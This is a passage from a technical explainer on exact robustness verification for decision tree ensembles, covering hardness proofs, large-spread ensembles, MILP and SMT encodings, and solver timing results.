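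Knapsack is NP-complete, but dynamic programming solves it quickly when the weights are whole numbers and the capacity C is not very large. The method goes through the T items one at a time and records the best value for every capacity from 0 to C, which takes about T × C steps. The 3-SAT ensembles contain no number larger than the number of clauses, so no similar method is fast for general trees unless P = NP.

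Real distances are rarely small whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues round them to a grid, which gives an incomplete verifier. Standard approximation algorithms for knapsack get within any chosen percentage of the optimal value in polynomial time, so the proof that no fast method can approximate r* for general ensembles does not extend to stumps.

For ℓ∞, adding a second test to each tree makes the problem hard. Deciding whether some assignment makes at least q out of m two-literal clauses true is NP-complete, although deciding whether all m can be true is easy. An ensemble can encode the NP-complete problem with one two-test tree per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. If the ensemble's score is the sum of these outputs minus (q − 0.5), it is positive exactly when at least q clauses are true.

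### Ensembles trained to be verifiable

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro, Pibiri and Prezza, 2023) allows deeper trees but restricts their thresholds. It calls an ensemble large-spread for radius ε if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

Suppose ε = 3 and two trees test the same feature, one at 10 and the other at 17. An attacker can move the feature's value by at most 3 in either direction, a range of 6, but the thresholds are 7 apart. The attacker can therefore use this feature to change the path through at most one of the trees. Attacks on different trees must use different features, so combining them doesn't cause the conflicts that rule out leaf tuples in an ordinary ensemble. The worked example is as far from large-spread as possible, because trees A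 and B use the same thresholds on both features.

The 2023 paper covers forests that take a majority vote. Every vote counts equally, so the attacker finds, for each tree, the smallest input change that flips its vote, and starts with the trees that need the smallest changes. This takes polynomial time for every norm.

In boosted ensembles the trees contribute different amounts. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2025), by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, shows that verification against ℓ∞ attacks remains easy for large-spread ensembles, taking time proportional to the number of nodes. The verifier finds the leaf in each tree that helps the attacker most, among those the attacker can reach, and adds up their values. In an ordinary ensemble this sum can be higher than any allowed input attains, but in a large-spread one the sum is exact because a single allowed input always reaches all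 the chosen leaves.

For finite p, the attacker again has to choose which trees' outputs to change within a limit on the total perturbation. An ensemble with one stump per feature is large-spread at every radius, since no two trees share a feature. The knapsack ensembles have this form, so verification for finite p remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles.

Calzavara and colleagues prove this separately, starting from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly G. In ℓ1, each number s becomes a stump that adds s to the score once its feature has risen by slightly less than s. The radius is G, so the chosen numbers can add up to at most G. The score must also reach G, so they have to add up to exactly G. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6, an attack exists for G = 8, because 3 + 5 = 8, but not for G = 10.

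The other cases of this proof have errors. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, extend it to p > 1 by raising the thresholds, the radius and the leaf values to the power p. For the numbers 3 and 4 with G = 5 and p = 2, this gives thresholds of 9 and 16, a radius of 25 and a required score of 25. Crossing both thresholds takes a perturbation of size about 18.4, which is within the radius, and gives a score of exactly 25. An attack therefore exists even though no subset of the numbers adds up to 5. The proof can be corrected by instead taking p-th roots of the original thresholds and radius and leaving the leaf values unchanged.

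They also claim NP-hardness for ℓ0, which cannot be right unless P = NP, because their own dynamic programme solves this case in polynomial time. It keeps one entry per tree and per number of changed features, and at most d features can change. ℓ0 is therefore easy for large-spread boosted ensembles, as ℓ∞ is. Their hardness proof fails because it creates s features for each number s. A 30-digit number would need about 10³⁰ features, so the translation does not run in polynomial time.

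However, the definition of large-spread is much stricter in ℓ0. One change can move a feature any distance, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough, and no two trees can test the same feature.

Calzavara and colleagues trained these models with a modified version of LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program. Each new tree cannot split a feature at a threshold within 2ε of one that an earlier tree used for that feature, and training stops early if no splits remain. They tested the method on three two-class datasets: images of T-shirts and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, handwritten 2s and 6s from MNIST, and spam and non-spam web pages from Webspam.

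The table lists accuracies for the best models of each kind. The times are the seconds needed to verify 500 inputs, using models of equal size. For the ordinary models, the team used the exact verifier SILVA for ℓ∞ and an integer-programming solver for ℓ0 and ℓ1.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Time, ordinary | Time, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
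| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 3,448 | 4 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 13 |
| Webspam | ℓ∞, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,142 | 4 |
| Webspam | ℓ0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 902 | 2 |
| Webspam | ℓ1, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 424 | 5 |

In ℓ∞, the restriction does not reduce accuracy to two decimal places. In ℓ0 and ℓ1, accuracy on Webspam drops by three points, which means roughly four errors per hundred pages instead of one. The restriction usually saves a lot of time, except on MNIST, where SILVA was as fast or faster. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this exception.

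Verifying a large-spread model also gives a definite answer. On Webspam at radius 0.0008, the large-spread model's robust accuracy is exactly 0.96. For the best ordinary model, SILVA could only place robust accuracy between 0.61 and 0.97 with a limit of 10 seconds per input.

Boosting also improved on the 2023 forests. On Webspam at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0006, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.97 and robust accuracy from 0.82 to 0.96.

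All these radii are small, and larger ones would restrict training much more. A radius of 0.015 lets about 33 trees place thresholds on a feature that runs from 0 to 1. At 0.3, the radius for which Chen and colleagues trained their robust MNIST models, only two trees could use the same pixel. The experiments don't show how accurate a model would be under that limit. The radius also has to be fixed before training, and the fast method doesn't cover larger changes.

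### Sensitivity over all inputs

The results so far concern changes to one given input, whereas sensitivity is a property of the whole model. A model is sensitive to a chosen set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can receive different labels. If the chosen feature is a person's gender, such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* that detecting sensitivity is NP-hard for trees of depth 3 or more, where depth is the largest number of tests on any path.

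Hardness at depth 3 also follows from the 3-SAT ensembles if the chosen set contains every feature. An ensemble is then sensitive if and only if it outputs each label for at least one input, and it outputs the positive label for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (2026) strengthens the result to trees of depth 1, even though stumps are easy to verify in ℓ∞. A small construction from subset sum, again with the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, shows why the result holds. Three stumps add 3, 5 and 6 when their features exceed 0.5. A fourth stump tests the sensitive feature and outputs −8.5 or −7.5.

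If the first three stumps add up to 8, changing the fourth feature moves the score from −0.5 to +0.5 and flips the label. If they add up to any other whole number, both scores have the same sign. The model is therefore sensitive to the fourth feature exactly when some of the numbers add up to 8. An attacker on a stump ensemble only has to push the score as far as possible in one direction, so each feature's value can be chosen separately. Finding a sensitive pair requires choosing the other features' values together, because their total must fall within a narrow window.

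The result at depth 1 depends on requiring the two labels to differ. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the two scores to differ by more than a set amount. This version is easy at depth 1 because, in a stump ensemble, unchanged features contribute equally to both scores and cancel out. Naik and colleagues credit the NP-hardness result to Ahmad and colleagues and work on a harder task, estimating how many regions of the input space contain a member of a sensitive pair. They tested their method on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6.

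In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study a related property, the glitch, where the score falls and then rises, or rises and then falls, as one feature increases over a short range. In the worked example, with x2 at 5, raising x1 takes the score from −1 to −3 and back to −1. They prove that detecting glitches of a given steepness is NP-complete for trees of depth 4. This result doesn't settle depths 2 and 3, but at depth 1 the problem is easy because the other features cancel out again.

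Fixing the number of features, d, makes sensitivity easy to detect. An algorithm can list the cells, group those that agree on all the features outside the chosen set, and check whether any group contains both labels. Keeping thresholds far apart does not make detection easy, because the four stumps in the construction test four different features, which makes the ensemble large-spread at every radius.

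## How does an exact solver find the smallest perturbation?

Most trained ensembles have many trees, many features and closely spaced thresholds, so none of the fast exact algorithms applies to them. The usual alternative is to write the search for r* in a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and solved it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. A MILP minimizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

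The score depends only on which tests the new input x′ passes, so the program includes variables for the test results but not for x′ itself. The solver chooses the results, which determine a cell, and x′ is the point in that cell closest to x.

### The model as linear constraints

The program has one binary variable for each distinct test, equal to 1 if x′ passes the test and 0 if it fails. The three trees in the worked example contain six tests, but trees A and B use the same two, so there are four variables: p4 for x1 ≤ 4, p6 for x1 ≤ 6, q3 for x2 ≤ 3 and q9 for x2 ≤ 9.

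Some combinations are impossible because an input with x1 ≤ 4 also has x1 ≤ 6. The constraint p4 ≤ p6 rules out passing the first test and failing the second, and q3 ≤ q9 does the same for x2. These two constraints reduce the 16 combinations of four binary variables to nine, one for each cell.

Each leaf also gets a variable, equal to 1 if x′ reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. The variables for tree A are a1, a2 and a3, in the order of the original table, and those for B and C are named the same way. An input reaches A's first leaf exactly when it passes the root test, so a1 = p4 and a2 + a3 = 1 − p4. Only inputs that fail the root test reach A's second test, so that test gives the inequalities a2 ≤ q3 and a3 ≤ 1 − q3 rather than equations. In a larger tree, the sum of the variables for all the leaves on one side of a test replaces the single leaf variable.

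The whole program for the input (2, 2) in ℓ∞ is to minimize r subject to:

| Purpose | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Order of thresholds | p4 ≤ p6, q3 ≤ q9 |
| Tree A | a1 = p4, a2 + a3 = 1 − p4, a2 ≤ q3, a3 ≤ 1 − q3 |
| Tree B | b1 = q3, b2 + b3 = 1 − q3, b2 ≤ p4, b3 ≤ 1 − p4 |
| Tree C | c1 = 1 − p6, c2 + c3 = p6, c2 ≤ q9, c3 ≤ 1 − q9 |
| Flipped label | −2a1 + 2a2 − a3 − 2b1 + 2b2 − b3 + c1 − c2 + 4c3 ≥ 0 |
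| Distance | 4 − 2p4 − 2p6 ≤ r, 7 − q3 − 6q9 ≤ r |

Only the four test variables have to be declared as whole numbers. The solver can treat the nine leaf variables as continuous between 0 and 1, because whole-number test results force them to be 0 or 1. For instance, if p4 = 0 and q3 = 1, then a1 = 0 and a3 ≤ 0, so a2 = 1. Kantchelian and colleagues declare the leaf variables continuous so that the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

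Strictly speaking, the label constraint should be "greater than 0", since a score of exactly 0 counts as negative by convention. MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, but requiring the score to be at least a small positive number has the same effect. This doesn't affect the example, because no cell in it scores 0.

### An objective for each norm

From x1 = 2, the input can stay at or below 4 with no change, land between 4 and 6 with a change of 2, or pass 6 with a change of 4. The expression 4 − 2p4 − 2p6 equals 0, 2 and 4 in these three cases. For x2, the expression 7 − q3 − 6q9 takes the values 0, 1 and 7. The same method works for any feature, because a feature with k thresholds has k + 1 intervals, and one can solve for the weights one interval at a time.

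| Norm | Expression to minimize |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 − p4 − q3 |
| ℓ1 | 11 − 2p4 − 2p6 − q3 − 6q9 |
| ℓ2, squared | 65 − 4p4 − 12p6 − q3 − 48q9 |
| ℓ∞ | r, with the two distance constraints above |

The ℓ2 program minimizes the squared distance because, unlike the distance itself, it is a sum over features. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any feature, which is not a sum either, so the ℓ∞ program needs the extra variable r and one constraint per feature.

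Weights can be positive or negative. If x1 started at 5, dropping to 4 and rising past 6 would each count as a change of 1, and the expression would be p4 + 1 − p6. If lowering the feature counted three times as much as raising it, the expression would be 3p4 + 1 − p6. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use this freedom to model attackers who find some changes harder than others. They point out that removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft.

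Constraints on x′ are just as easy to add. Suppose K binary features encode one categorical variable, so that exactly one of them is 1 in any genuine input. If each feature has a test "xi < 0.5", the constraint is that the K test variables add up to K − 1. Without this constraint, the solver could return an input that belongs to two categories, which no attacker could produce.

### Branch and bound

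The program is small compared with the number of leaf tuples. It has at most one binary variable per test, one continuous variable per leaf and one more for ℓ∞. Take a model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, the size of the boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues attacked. Even if every tree is full, that makes 15,000 binary variables, 16,000 leaf variables and fewer than 47,000 constraints. The same model has about 10¹²⁰⁴ leaf tuples. (The constraints do get longer in deep trees, since each leaf appears once for every test above it.)

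So the program is quick to write down, and the slow part is searching over the binary variables. Solvers search by branch and bound, which relies on the LP relaxation. This is the same program, except that the binary variables may take any value between 0 and 1, and algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. The relaxation still allows every whole-number solution, so its optimum is a lower bound on r*.

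If the test variables in the relaxation's solution are all whole numbers, that solution is the answer. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional test variable and creates two branches, fixing the variable at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It then solves the relaxation of each branch and continues in the same way, keeping the best whole-number solution found so far. It can discard a branch if the branch's relaxation has no solution or has an optimum no better than that best solution.

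In the worked example, the first relaxation has an optimum of 44/37, about 1.19, and all four tests are fractional. Suppose the solver branches on x2 ≤ 3:

| Tests fixed so far | Optimum of the relaxation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.19 | branch on x2 ≤ 3 |
| x2 ≤ 3 | 3 | p6 is 1/2, so branch on x1 ≤ 6 |
| x2 > 3 | 2.2 | q9 is 4/5, so branch on x2 ≤ 9 |
| x2 ≤ 3, x1 > 6 | 4 | whole numbers: keep as best solution |
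| x2 ≤ 3, x1 ≤ 6 | no solution | discard |
| x2 > 3, x2 ≤ 9 | no solution | discard |
| x2 > 9 | 7 | worse than 4: discard |

No branches remain, so r* = 4. The search solved seven linear programs for a plane with nine cells, which saves little. In a large ensemble, however, a branch discarded after a few tests can contain a huge number of cells.

A solver that runs out of time can still report a lower and an upper bound on r*. After the fourth row, for example, the best solution has distance 4 and the lowest bound among the open branches is 2.2, so r* is between 2.2 and 4.

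In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of tests. Kantchelian and colleagues encountered such a case when they attacked the model they had trained to resist ℓ0 changes, and the solver was still opening new branches after a day. The search time depends largely on how close the relaxation's bound is to the true optimum. In the example, the bound of 1.19 is far below the optimum of 4.

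### Where the relaxation loses accuracy

In the relaxation, a tree can divide its weight among several leaves. These are the fractions behind the optimum of 44/37, with p4 and p6 at 26/37, q3 at 11/37 and q9 at 34/37:

| Tree | Weight on each leaf | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26/37 on −2, 11/37 on +2 | −30/37 |
| B | 11/37 on −2, 26/37 on +2 | +30/37 |
| C | 11/37 on +1, 23/37 on −1, 3/37 on +4 | 0 |

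The score is 0, which satisfies the label constraint. The solution puts weight on tree A's +2 leaf, which needs x2 ≤ 3, and on tree B's +2 leaf, which needs x2 > 3. No input reaches both, but setting the test to 11/37 allows some weight on each. The solution also puts a little weight on tree C's +4 leaf, which a real input can reach only by moving x2 by 7.

This solution is a weighted average of three real cells. The cell with x1 ≤ 4 and x2 > 9 has weight 3/37, the one below it has weight 23/37, and the bottom right cell has weight 11/37. Their scores are +4, −1 and +1, so most of the weight is on a cell that doesn't flip the label. Averaging also understates the distance. The cells are at distances 7, 1 and 4, whose weighted average is about 2.4, but the relaxation averages the change in each feature separately and takes the larger result. Both averages are 44/37, or about 1.2, because x1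 and x2 change mostly in different cells.

Adding more constraints that describe the trees would not remove this solution, because any linear constraint that holds for every real input also holds for an average of real inputs. Branching works because it makes the solver choose one side of a test.

The relaxation can also accept combinations that are not averages of real inputs. The unsatisfiable formula from the 3-SAT reduction, with the four clauses (a or b), (not a or b), (not a or not b) and (a or not b), gave an ensemble that scores −1 on every input. If both test variables are set to 1/2, the tree for (a or b) can put half its weight on the leaf for "a true", half on the leaf for "a false, b true", and none on the bad leaf. The other three trees can do the same. Every tree then contributes +1, so the relaxation allows a score of +4 for a model that never scores above −1. The label constraint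 requires only a score of 0. From an input with both features at 0, the relaxation reaches that score by shifting each test variable by 0.1, so its optimum is an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05, although no adversarial example exists.

In the relaxation, the input must pass the same fraction of each test in every tree, but the combinations of tests it passes can differ between trees. For example, the half with a false has b true in the tree for (a or b), but b false in the tree for (a or not b). Adding trees creates more opportunities for such inconsistencies.

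The relaxation would be even looser under a more obvious encoding. A common way to write "if p4 = 0, then x1 is at least 4" is to include x1 as a variable and require x1 ≥ 4 − M × p4, where M is a constant large enough to switch the constraint off when p4 = 1. If x1 can't be negative, M = 4 is enough. But setting p4 to 1/2 then requires only x1 ≥ 2, which the input (2, 2) already satisfies, so the solver can do this without changing the input. In the program above, setting p4 to 1/2 requires a perturbation of at least 1. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid these "big-M" constraints for this reason, although their encoding is slightly more complicated.

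### Yes-or-no questions for SMT solvers

Two papers from 2019 used a different kind of solver, one for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). SMT extends the satisfiability problem for logical formulas by allowing statements about numbers, such as x1 ≤ 4, in place of plain true-or-false variables. An SMT solver searches for values that make the whole formula true and returns them if it finds them. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such values exist.

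In *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) turn each tree into a logical formula with one alternative per leaf. For tree A, whose output is w, the formula is (x1 ≤ 4 and w = −2) or (x1 > 4 and x2 ≤ 3 and w = 2) or (x1 > 4 and x2 > 3 and w = −1). They join the formulas for all trees with "and", define the score as the sum of the outputs, and require that each feature stay within ε of its original value and that the label change. A solution to the combined formula is an adversarial example, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, the input is robust at radius ε.

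Before calling the solver, the tool VeriGB deletes every leaf that the attacker can't reach within ε. For a model with several classes, it runs a separate search for each rival class in parallel and stops them all as soon as one succeeds. For a model that predicts a number, it checks whether a small change to the input can move the prediction by more than a set amount, for example whether changing a house's measurements by up to 160 square feet can move its estimated price by more than $100,000.

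An SMT solver searches by assigning truth values to the comparisons and checking whether the arithmetic is consistent. When it finds a contradiction, it identifies the assignments that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. This can be effective, as in the worked example. At ε = 4, x1 can't exceed 6 and x2 can't exceed 9, so tree C has only its −1 leaf left. A positive score then needs more than 1 from A and B together, which is possible only with +2 from both. That requires both x2 ≤ 3 and x2 > 3, so the score can't be positive.

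A known radius helps the MILP just as much. With p6 and q9 fixed at 1, its relaxation has no solution, because A and B can't sum to more than 0 even with fractional leaves. Much of the branching in the earlier table served to rule out changes larger than 4 or to determine their objective values.

In ℓ∞, a fixed-radius method can find r* exactly, though it needs several calls. The smallest change always ends at a threshold, so r* equals the distance from some feature's value to one of its thresholds. For (2, 2), the candidates are 1, 2, 4 and 7. Two calls show that the model is robust at ε = 3 but not at ε = 5, so r* is 4. With 15,000 distinct thresholds, binary search would need about 14 calls.

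*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma et al., 2019) uses a slightly different formula. Each path becomes an implication ("if x1 ≤ 4, then w = −2"), and all the implications must hold at once. The meaning is the same because an input follows exactly one path through each tree. The larger difference is that the method can check any statement about inputs and outputs, over any range of inputs. Robustness around one input is the special case where the range is a small box.

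Sato and colleagues trained a model of house prices with 100 trees of depth up to 3 and checked three properties over the whole range of the training data. The solver proved in a single call that the predicted price never reaches 10 million. It found counterexamples to the other two properties: houses with at least 7,000 square feet of living space and a predicted price below 500,000, and houses with a predicted price of 50,000 or less. One counterexample isn't enough to block all violating inputs, so the researchers grow a box around it, checking one neighbouring slice at a time, until the slices contain no more violations. They then exclude the box and search again. For the property about large houses, this took 822 solver calls, and the resulting boxes also contain some inputs that don't violate the property.

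Engineers still use SMT in much the same way. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks an XGBoost model that predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. It writes each tree as a nested if-then-else expression, so tree A would be "if x1 ≤ 4 then −2, else if x2 ≤ 3 then 2, else −1". The sum of the model's 100 depth-5 trees has 2,380 leaf terms over only four features. The paper also warns that XGBoost stores a constant base score separately from the trees, so an encoding that omits it describes a different model.

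SMT solvers for linear arithmetic calculate with exact fractions, whereas Gurobi uses floating-point numbers and accepts solutions that violate constraints by up to a tiny tolerance. A proof from an SMT solver is therefore safer when a score is very close to 0. Neither encoding reproduces the rounding errors XGBoost makes when it adds up leaf values, so running any adversarial example through the actual model is still worthwhile.

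### Pseudo-Boolean, MILP and decision-diagram encodings since 2025

The newest encodings come mostly from work on sensitivity, where the solver must find two inputs instead of one. They use two copies of the MILP's ordered test variables, one for each input, and set the copies equal for every feature that must not change.

Ahmad and colleagues removed the continuous variables. They use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients and variables that are either 0 or 1. Each node of a tree has a variable that is 1 if the input visits it. An input that visits a node must then visit the "yes" child if it passes the node's test and the "no" child if it fails. Only the leaf values are real numbers, so Ahmad and colleagues multiply them by a constant α and round the results to whole numbers.

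They always round in the attacker's favour. If the solver finds no sensitive pair, none exists, but a pair it finds may fall slightly short of the required scores. With m trees, the shortfall in each score is at most (m + 1)/α. In their experiments, they set α to ten times the number of trees, so the shortfall for 100 trees is at most 0.101. They also required one input to have a predicted probability of at least 0.65 and the other at most 0.35, or scores of at least 0.62 and at most −0.62, so the two labels must differ even after rounding. Someone who required only a change of label would have no such margin and would have to check each pair on the model. For any given model, a large enough α removes the problem.

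Ahmad and colleagues argue that the problem resembles knapsack, with a little arithmetic at the end, and that a general SMT encoding obscures this structure. Their own encoding was much faster on their benchmarks. The choice of solver seems to have mattered less than the encoding, since they used Z3, the same SMT solver as Einziger's and Sato's teams, and a specialized pseudo-Boolean solver performed about the same. The approach should carry over to robustness at a fixed ℓ∞ radius, because one copy of the input is enough and the radius fixes the result of every test that the attacker can't change.

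A year later, *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* returned to MILP to find sensitive pairs that resemble real data. Without that requirement, a solver often returns unrealistic inputs, such as two meaningless blobs that a model of handwritten digits classified as a 3 and an 8. To favor realistic inputs, the paper used an objective that scores an input by how common each of its feature values is, which is hard to add to pseudo-Boolean constraints. A direct adaptation of the program by Kantchelian and colleagues was slower than the pseudo-Boolean encoding, but the paper's optimized version was faster and handled up to 800 trees of depth 8. An SMT solver helped exclude regions that contain little data.

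Naik and colleagues needed to count sensitive regions, which is impractical to do by finding one solution at a time. They represent the ensemble as an algebraic decision diagram, a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends in the total score. It resembles the single merged tree described earlier, except that identical parts are stored once and shared. Adding the trees' diagrams together gives an exact representation of the whole model, which makes counting straightforward. But the diagram can become very large, and compiling it for the entire ensemble was too inefficient. They therefore split the problem into parts, count each part separately, and estimate the size of the union, since the parts can overlap. This gives an approximate count whose error is, with high probability, within a guaranteed margin.

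## How does exact solving time grow with the ensemble?

Most published timings of exact solvers come from one set of models. In 2019, Chen and colleagues trained XGBoost models with 4 to 1,000 trees of depth 4 to 8 on nine public datasets. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 so that distances on different datasets are comparable, and they released the models.

Zhang and colleagues ran the MILP on these models with Gurobi and 20 threads. The table gives the average time per input, over 50 inputs for ℓ1 and up to 500 for ℓ∞ (50 for the four slowest models). For models with more than two classes, the tree count combines the trees for two classes, and the number of tests is calculated as if every tree were full.

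| Dataset | Features | Trees | Depth | Tests, at most | Time, ℓ∞ | Time, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 252 | 0.013 s | 0.012 s |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 620 | 0.084 s | 0.080 s |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 8 | 15,300 | 6.6 s | 3.3 s |
| webspam | 254 | 100 | 8 | 25,500 | 27.5 s | 4.2 s |
| covtype | 54 | 160 | 8 | 40,800 | 10 min | 5 min |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 8 | 76,500 | 52 min | 25 min |
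| MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 102,000 | 375 s | 57 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 102,000 | 15 min | 70 s |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 15,000 | 28.7 s | 2.5 s |

The HIGGS model has 75 times as many trees as the breast-cancer model, and its ℓ∞ time is 240,000 times as long. At 52 minutes per input, finding r* for 1,000 HIGGS inputs would take 36 days. Chen and colleagues timed the same models a year earlier and got averages within a factor of 1.8 of these (68 minutes for HIGGS, for example), so differences smaller than that mean little.

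### More trees and deeper trees

The nine models also differ in their data, features and depth, so the table can't isolate the effect of adding trees. Chen and colleagues isolated that effect, but only on ijcnn1, a dataset with 22 features. They trained robust models with different numbers of trees and found that the MILP's time rose with the number of trees, faster than that of their own approximate verifier.

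Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) ran a broader test in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They verified random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, and plotted the results for four datasets. They used the same MILP, but solved it with the open-source solver SCIP on a single core. For each forest, they searched for the radius at which an attacker can flip about 10% of the correctly classified inputs, and recorded the solver's total time for the search.

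Forests with a tenth as many trees were 10 to more than 1,000 times faster to verify. If time grows as a power of the number of trees, the exponent is between 1 and a little over 3. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that time grows exponentially with both depth and the number of trees, though they also say that the same curves grow exponentially "or with some large polynomial". Five tree counts and five depths are too few to distinguish exponential from polynomial growth.

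Solving time would grow exponentially with depth even if it were only proportional to the size of the program, because each extra level roughly doubles the number of tests in a full tree. A tree of depth 3 has up to 7 tests, and a tree of depth 9 has up to 511. The curves for depth also reflect a change in radius, because the radius that the search ended on shrank as the trees got deeper on three of the four datasets.

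### Why tree count is a poor guide

The model with the most trees in the table is one of the faster ones to solve. It has 1,000 trees that separate handwritten 2s from 6s, but each has at most 15 tests, so the whole model has about as many tests as the 60-tree ijcnn1 model. Across the table, solving time follows the number of tests more closely than the number of trees. Naik and colleagues, in their work on counting sensitive regions, similarly recommend measuring size by the total number of tests rather than by tree count and depth. This also fits the MILP, which has one binary variable per distinct test. However, none of these experiments varied the number of distinct thresholds while keeping everything else fixed.

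HIGGS doesn't fit this explanation. It has fewer tests than MNIST but takes eight times as long. One difference is that its tests are concentrated on 28 features, with up to about 2,700 per feature, against 130 per pixel for MNIST. When many trees test the same feature, moving that feature changes the leaves of many trees, and a move that helps in one tree can hurt in another, as with trees A and B in the worked example. This concentration could also make the search easier, because fixing the result of one test settles many others on the same feature. The timings suggest that the first effect is stronger on HIGGS, but this is a guess from one model.

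Comparing forests with boosted models gives better evidence that something other than size affects solving time. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest on HIGGS with the same number of trees and the same depth as the boosted model. The MILP took 20.9 seconds per input on the forest and 52 minutes on the boosted model, about 150 times as long. It was also faster on the forests for the other six larger datasets, by factors of 8 to 86.

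Gerlach and colleagues found the opposite in a second experiment, in which they tuned eight kinds of model for accuracy and robustness on six datasets and then verified each at a fixed radius. Boosted models were about ten times faster to verify than ordinary forests. Tuning let the models differ in the number and depth of their trees, and the team leaves open how much of the gap comes from size. Tuned forests often have much deeper trees than boosted models. For example, Kantchelian and colleagues' best forest for their digit task had 80 trees of depth up to 22, whereas their boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4.

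In both studies, the kind of model that was faster to verify was also less accurate. On HIGGS, the forest classified 70.2% of the test inputs correctly and the boosted model 76.0%. In the 2025 study, the boosted models had lower median accuracy than the ordinary forests on all six datasets. A model that fits its data less closely may have a simpler decision boundary, which would make the search shorter. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why neither family is always faster.

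### The choice of norm

Changing the norm changes only the distance measure in the MILP, not the trees, tests or leaf constraints, but on MNIST the average time falls from 375 seconds in ℓ∞ to 32.5 seconds in ℓ2. The ratio of ℓ∞ time to ℓ1 time depends heavily on the number of features. It is about 7 to 13 for the three image models with 784 features, about 7 for webspam with 254, about 2 for the models with 22 to 54, and close to 1 for the two models with the fewest features.

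A likely reason is that the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. Once one pixel has changed by some amount, the other 783 can change by as much without increasing the distance. The relaxation can then combine small fractional gains from hundreds of pixels, and many solutions have the same distance, so the solver has little to guide its search. In ℓ1 and ℓ2, every additional change increases the distance.

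### Robust training and the distance to the boundary

Chen and colleagues also trained a robust version of each model, choosing every split for its performance under the worst allowed perturbation. On Fashion-MNIST, Zhang and colleagues report an average time of 15 minutes for the standard model and, in an appendix that uses equal sample sizes for both models, 29 minutes for the robust one. They also report an average of 74 minutes for the robust model, but that figure comes from a larger sample of inputs, so comparing it with the 15 minutes exaggerates the effect of robust training.

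The average r* is nearly the same in the two samples (0.076 and 0.078), so the inputs in the larger sample were not farther from the boundary on average. A few very slow inputs could have raised the average time, or the machine may have been busier. An average over 50 inputs is not very reliable when the time per input varies this much.

The next table compares robust and standard models with equal sample sizes. The first column of numbers shows how many times larger the average r* was for the robust model in Chen and colleagues' measurements. The other two show how many times longer the solver took.

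| Dataset | Growth in r* | Growth in time, Chen and colleagues | Growth in time, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| covtype | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| breast-cancer | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| diabetes | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| HIGGS | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| webspam | 20 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 24 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

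Robust training slowed verification on the four datasets where it moved the boundary at least five times farther away, and sped it up on the other five. Both studies agree on the direction for all nine datasets. With the larger samples, HIGGS and covtype also become slower, by a factor of 1.4, but the same four datasets still slow down the most, by factors of 3 to 6.

This pattern supports the idea that distance matters. The solver has to rule out every combination of leaves nearer than the closest adversarial example, and there are more of these when that example is farther away. But distance can't be the only cause, since time does not rise steadily with it. On MNIST, r* grew most, but the time only about doubled. The largest slowdown, on MNIST 2 vs. 6, could also come from tree depth, because the robust model there has trees of depth 6 and the standard model has trees of depth 4. Distance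 doesn't explain the gap in solving time between forests and boosted models either. On HIGGS, the forest was far faster to solve even though its average r* was larger than the boosted model's (0.006 against 0.004).

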